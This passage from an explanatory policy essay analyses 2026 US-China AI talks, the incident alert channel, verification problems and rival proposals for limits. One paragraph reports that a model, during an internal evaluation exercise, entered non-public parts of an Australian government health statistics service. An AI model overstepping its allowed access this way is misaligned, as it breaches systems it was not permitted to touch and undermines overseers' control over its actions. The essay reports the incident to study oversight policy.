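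Chips outside the declared data centers would escape the threat. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could track 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A much more efficient algorithm would shorten that time, which is one reason the plan tries to slow research on algorithms. A commenter on the group's blog quotes its estimate that such a project would have less than a 10 percent chance of success in the scenario, which the group thinks would make cheating pointless. The commenter objects that China might sign simply to slow the United States down, and treat the secret project as a bonus.

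*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique, argues that the two governments would still lack a clear signal to act on. Radar could show incoming missiles during the Cold War, but under Plan A the governments would rely on a panel of experts who often disagreed. The critique also finds no procedure for settling disputes before they reach the point of destruction. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes a breakthrough that American regulators consider dangerous but Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until China gives way.

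A government might also use its power over the other's chips for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China could gain from destroying both countries' computing power if its economy depended less on AI than America's. Leaders would have to accept this definite risk for protection against one that many of them still doubt. One of the plan's authors replied that openness and mutual vulnerability would significantly improve on the present, even if governments had to settle disputes case by case. He conceded that the argument for China to agree would be much weaker if China caught up or did not believe that a gap of a few months could be fatal.

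## What the United States and China agreed in 2026, and why

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. These commitments don't require either government to reveal how capable its country's models are. The two countries have agreed to nothing as ambitious as Plan A.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

When President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China had not held an official dialogue on AI since May 2024 (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). During the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the delegations were discussing AI guardrails. They planned a protocol to keep non-state groups from exploiting the strongest models, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026).

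On May 19, China's foreign ministry announced that Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but not AI.

At talks in Manhattan on September 20, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents. The talks did not cover export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry then announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of that month's trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

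Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the official Chinese list of results. Under the seventh item, the two countries would establish a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The American version has the same content but is called the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as Stan reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The Chinese list uses only "AI".

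On October 8, a journalist asked a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson suggested asking the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. In November, Bessent said that the two countries would use a dialogue in Shenzhen to share methods of testing models and create the alert channel, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

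Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The table gives three accounts of what they said about AI.

| Account | Content |
|---|---|
| Trump, to NBC | Both leaders favor "at least minimum guardrails", which they did not define |
| Bessent, to CNBC | Both agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI |
| Chinese state media | Xi called for closer communication on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control |

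Trump's remarks come from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a summary of the interview, and Bessent's come from AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged human control, but not that the two leaders agreed on it, and does not mention military decisions.

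The leaders discussed AI in November. None of the three accounts mentions a separate session of the dialogue or a working incident channel, so it is unclear whether their officials held the exchange due that month.

### What the agreement leaves open

The Chinese list from September contains no limit on AI development, no inspections and no duty to disclose what a model can do. News reports on the American statement don't mention any of these either. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents it would cover, or what should happen after an alert.

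The missing definition matters because accidents already happen. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. The company found no evidence that the model accessed individual patients' records. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, American officials would have had no published rule for deciding whether to send an alert.

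The channel could keep such an accident from looking like an attack. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that governments could easily mistake a cyber incident involving AI for intentional escalation. But a government that had attacked could also claim it was an accident, so an alert is the kind of plain statement that Fearon considered almost worthless.

Suppose that 80 of every 100 serious intrusions by a rival's AI are accidents and 20 are attacks, and that the rival passes off half of its attacks as accidents. If it also reports every real accident, it sends 90 alerts, of which 80 (89 percent) are true, and the 10 unreported intrusions are all attacks. But if the rival learns of only half its accidents in time to report them, it sends 50 alerts, of which 40 are true, and 40 of the 50 unreported intrusions are accidents too. An intrusion is then 80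 percent likely to be an accident with or without an alert, so the alert doesn't help distinguish accidents from attacks.

The channel is therefore useful only if each government hears quickly about accidents at its own companies. An alert would be more convincing if it included something an attacker would not want to give away, such as instructions for shutting the model out. Governments may hesitate to provide such details, because a warning can also show a rival how advanced the sender's models are.

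The agreement on military AI is vague about which decisions require a human. In one interview, Bessent said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should start without one. A general who ordered an attack and let an AI system choose every target would meet the second standard but not the first. A rival could not verify compliance with either standard from outside, because a missile strike looks the same whether a person or an AI system chose the target.

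### Why they agreed to so little

Rivals that cannot judge each other's capabilities might well settle for a dialogue and a communication channel, but so might rivals with other reasons to avoid limits.

There is good evidence that each government doubts the other's honesty. EconoTimes reported that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggested starting with limited technical exchanges but warned that distrust between the governments could hinder progress. The incident channel is also evidence of this doubt, because governments would need it less if each could tell a rival's accident from an attack.

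There is less evidence that doubt about capabilities prevented a stronger agreement. In the bargaining example, uncertainty blocks a deal only if the two sides' hopes of winning are too high to satisfy together. Bessent sounded confident in November, when he estimated that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own AI chips and related technology. But the Chinese statements on the talks contain no similar claim to be winning. If neither government could tell who would win, both should have found a limit easier to accept.

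The evidence is stronger for the wish to keep or close a lead, because both governments have acted on it. In May, Bessent called it "of utmost importance" that the United States stay ahead. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centers. China has ordered few of the H200 chips that it may still buy from the American company Nvidia, which Bessent attributes to China's effort to develop its own chips.

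A limit on training would have kept the United States from extending its lead and might have kept China from closing it. A channel for reporting accidents does neither, so both governments could accept it and go on competing. Bessent said the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

American domestic politics also worked against limits. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". According to Stan, the United States also asked the G20, a group of major economies, not to govern AI. On the day he met Xi, Trump said he opposed strong AI regulation and would not allow it. The administration objects to binding rules in general, so even perfect knowledge of Chinese capabilities would not remove its objection.

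Much less is public about the debate in Beijing, but China may have wanted the talks more than any limit they could produce. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* observes that China seemed to treat the earlier AI dialogue as a way to stabilize relations, much like past climate talks. The American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, treated it more as a way to manage risk. If China still wants a calmer relationship, simply holding a dialogue achieves part of that aim.

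The two countries also distrust each other for reasons unrelated to AI. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists several from the weeks around the May visit. The United States had sanctioned Chinese firms for supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces, and prosecutors had charged a California mayor with acting as an illegal Chinese agent. In Shenzhen, Xi warned Trump about Taiwan.

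This distrust has not prevented all cooperation. By China's account, the two countries' police forces worked together on several drug cases and arrested dozens of suspects. Each government can see whether the other has made an arrest, but not whether a rival's laboratory has kept to a limit on training. General distrust therefore probably hinders cooperation more when compliance is hard to check.

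That might make doubts about verification the best explanation, and the tools for checking an AI agreement are immature. But there is no public sign that either government proposed a limit in 2026 and the other rejected it as impossible to check, as happened with the American offer of a missile freeze in 1964. If officials proposed nothing, the public record doesn't show whether they knew that verification would fail or did not want a limit.

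On this evidence, the wish to compete and American opposition to regulation best explain why there are no limits, while fear of misunderstanding best explains why there is a channel. The explanations also reinforce one another, because a government that wants to stay ahead has little reason to fund research on verification, and without that research it can always object that limits cannot be verified.

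### Opposite conclusions from the same gap

Advocates of very different policies start from the same fact, that Chinese models are behind American ones but not by much.

Some want the United States to extend its lead first. Anthropic has asked for tighter export controls, and Bessent calls the lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The race models partly support this position, because a leader that is far enough ahead can take the time to be careful. But a laggard short of chips may not be careful too, and extra months do not make the leader safer if it uses them to go faster.

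Others see the lead as a reason to negotiate now. Bessent suggested in May that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. A co-author of Plan A conceded that China would have much less reason to accept the plan if it caught up. On this view, the lead is most useful for bargaining, and will become less useful if Chinese companies continue to advance. But the country that is ahead tends to ask for better terms, and China may refuse a limit that would keep it permanently behind.

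A third group favors negotiation because the two countries are close in AI capability. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, interprets the September deal as an acknowledgment that each country is serious competition for the other. If the race is decisive, close rivals have the most to gain from an agreement, because without one they would cut safety the most. David Sacks, however, took Kimi K3's success as a reason for lighter regulation, so that American companies could move faster.

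The timing of the deal fits the third argument only loosely. The United States proposed the alert system about two months after Moonshot released Kimi K3, when many Americans had just concluded that the gap was smaller than they had thought. But the governments had already agreed in May to hold a dialogue, and accidents with AI models gave them another reason to want a channel.

A more accurate estimate of the gap would not end this dispute, because people who agree that the lead is six months will still want to extend it if they think export controls work and trade it away if they think the controls fail. The two sides also disagree about how dangerous the race is. If the danger seems small, even a tiny chance of winning outright can look better than a shared limit.

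### First steps that both sides' experts accept

American and Chinese specialists disagree less than their governments do about where to begin. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes a regular exchange of research and plans for assessing risky models, rather than a negotiation over mutual concessions. Limits on releasing models might follow, but only after gradual confidence-building had restored some trust. Talks on export controls would proceed separately.

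Chinese experts make similar recommendations. The newsletter aisafetychina quotes a Tsinghua scholar who calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and prefers narrow topics where interests overlap. Her examples include exchanges on how to evaluate models, AI crisis simulations, and a channel for incidents. Xiao, also at Tsinghua, argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

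The 2026 agreement resembles these proposals, so it may reflect what specialists considered achievable as well as what politicians would tolerate. Sharing test methods could be useful, since estimates of the gap differ partly because testers measured different things. If the two governments used the same tests, they could at least debate the same measurements. They would still learn nothing about each other's internal models unless they also shared results.

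The drawback of building confidence gradually is that AI continues to advance in the meantime. The Institute for Progress proposes that governments develop verification tools now, before they have agreed on anything to verify. Governments can do this alongside the Brookings plan, and it would keep a future negotiation from stalling for lack of equipment.

A role-playing game called Intelligence Rising offers some evidence on how people behave in such a race. Players act for governments and AI companies, and they can keep some of their moves secret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games and reports that races destabilized them. Players repeatedly made international agreements, but they had recurring trouble keeping those agreements intact and protecting AI projects from theft.

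If secrets make agreements fragile, governments should disclose progress early so that a rival is not alarmed to discover it late. The games only weakly support this conclusion. The evidence comes from facilitators' observations rather than a controlled comparison of games with secret and visible progress, so it cannot show how much of the instability secrecy caused. Players also face no real war if they miscalculate, and the designers' beliefs about AI shaped the rules.

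### Who else should take part

The two governments disagree about whether other countries should help govern AI. In September a Chinese spokesperson called for the United Nations to be the main channel, with the dialogue between China and the United States alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Kratsios rejects any global "scheme of control". In November, after reports that the United States and nine other countries had signed a declaration on AI, China objected to closed and exclusive groups, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026).

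These separate efforts look like the overlapping institutions that the Carnegie Endowment predicted in 2024. Each government prefers the forum where it expects more support, so it has a reason to leave the bilateral dialogue weak.

Britain wants a broader agreement that would also require more information. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it leads the G20 in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks, and the disclosure of risks and incidents (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

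A duty to disclose risks would go further than the US-China channel, through which each government decides what to report. It could reveal a dangerous internal model before an accident, if independent checkers had enough access to notice when a country left something out. But Britain would first have to persuade the United States, which has already asked the G20 to leave AI alone.
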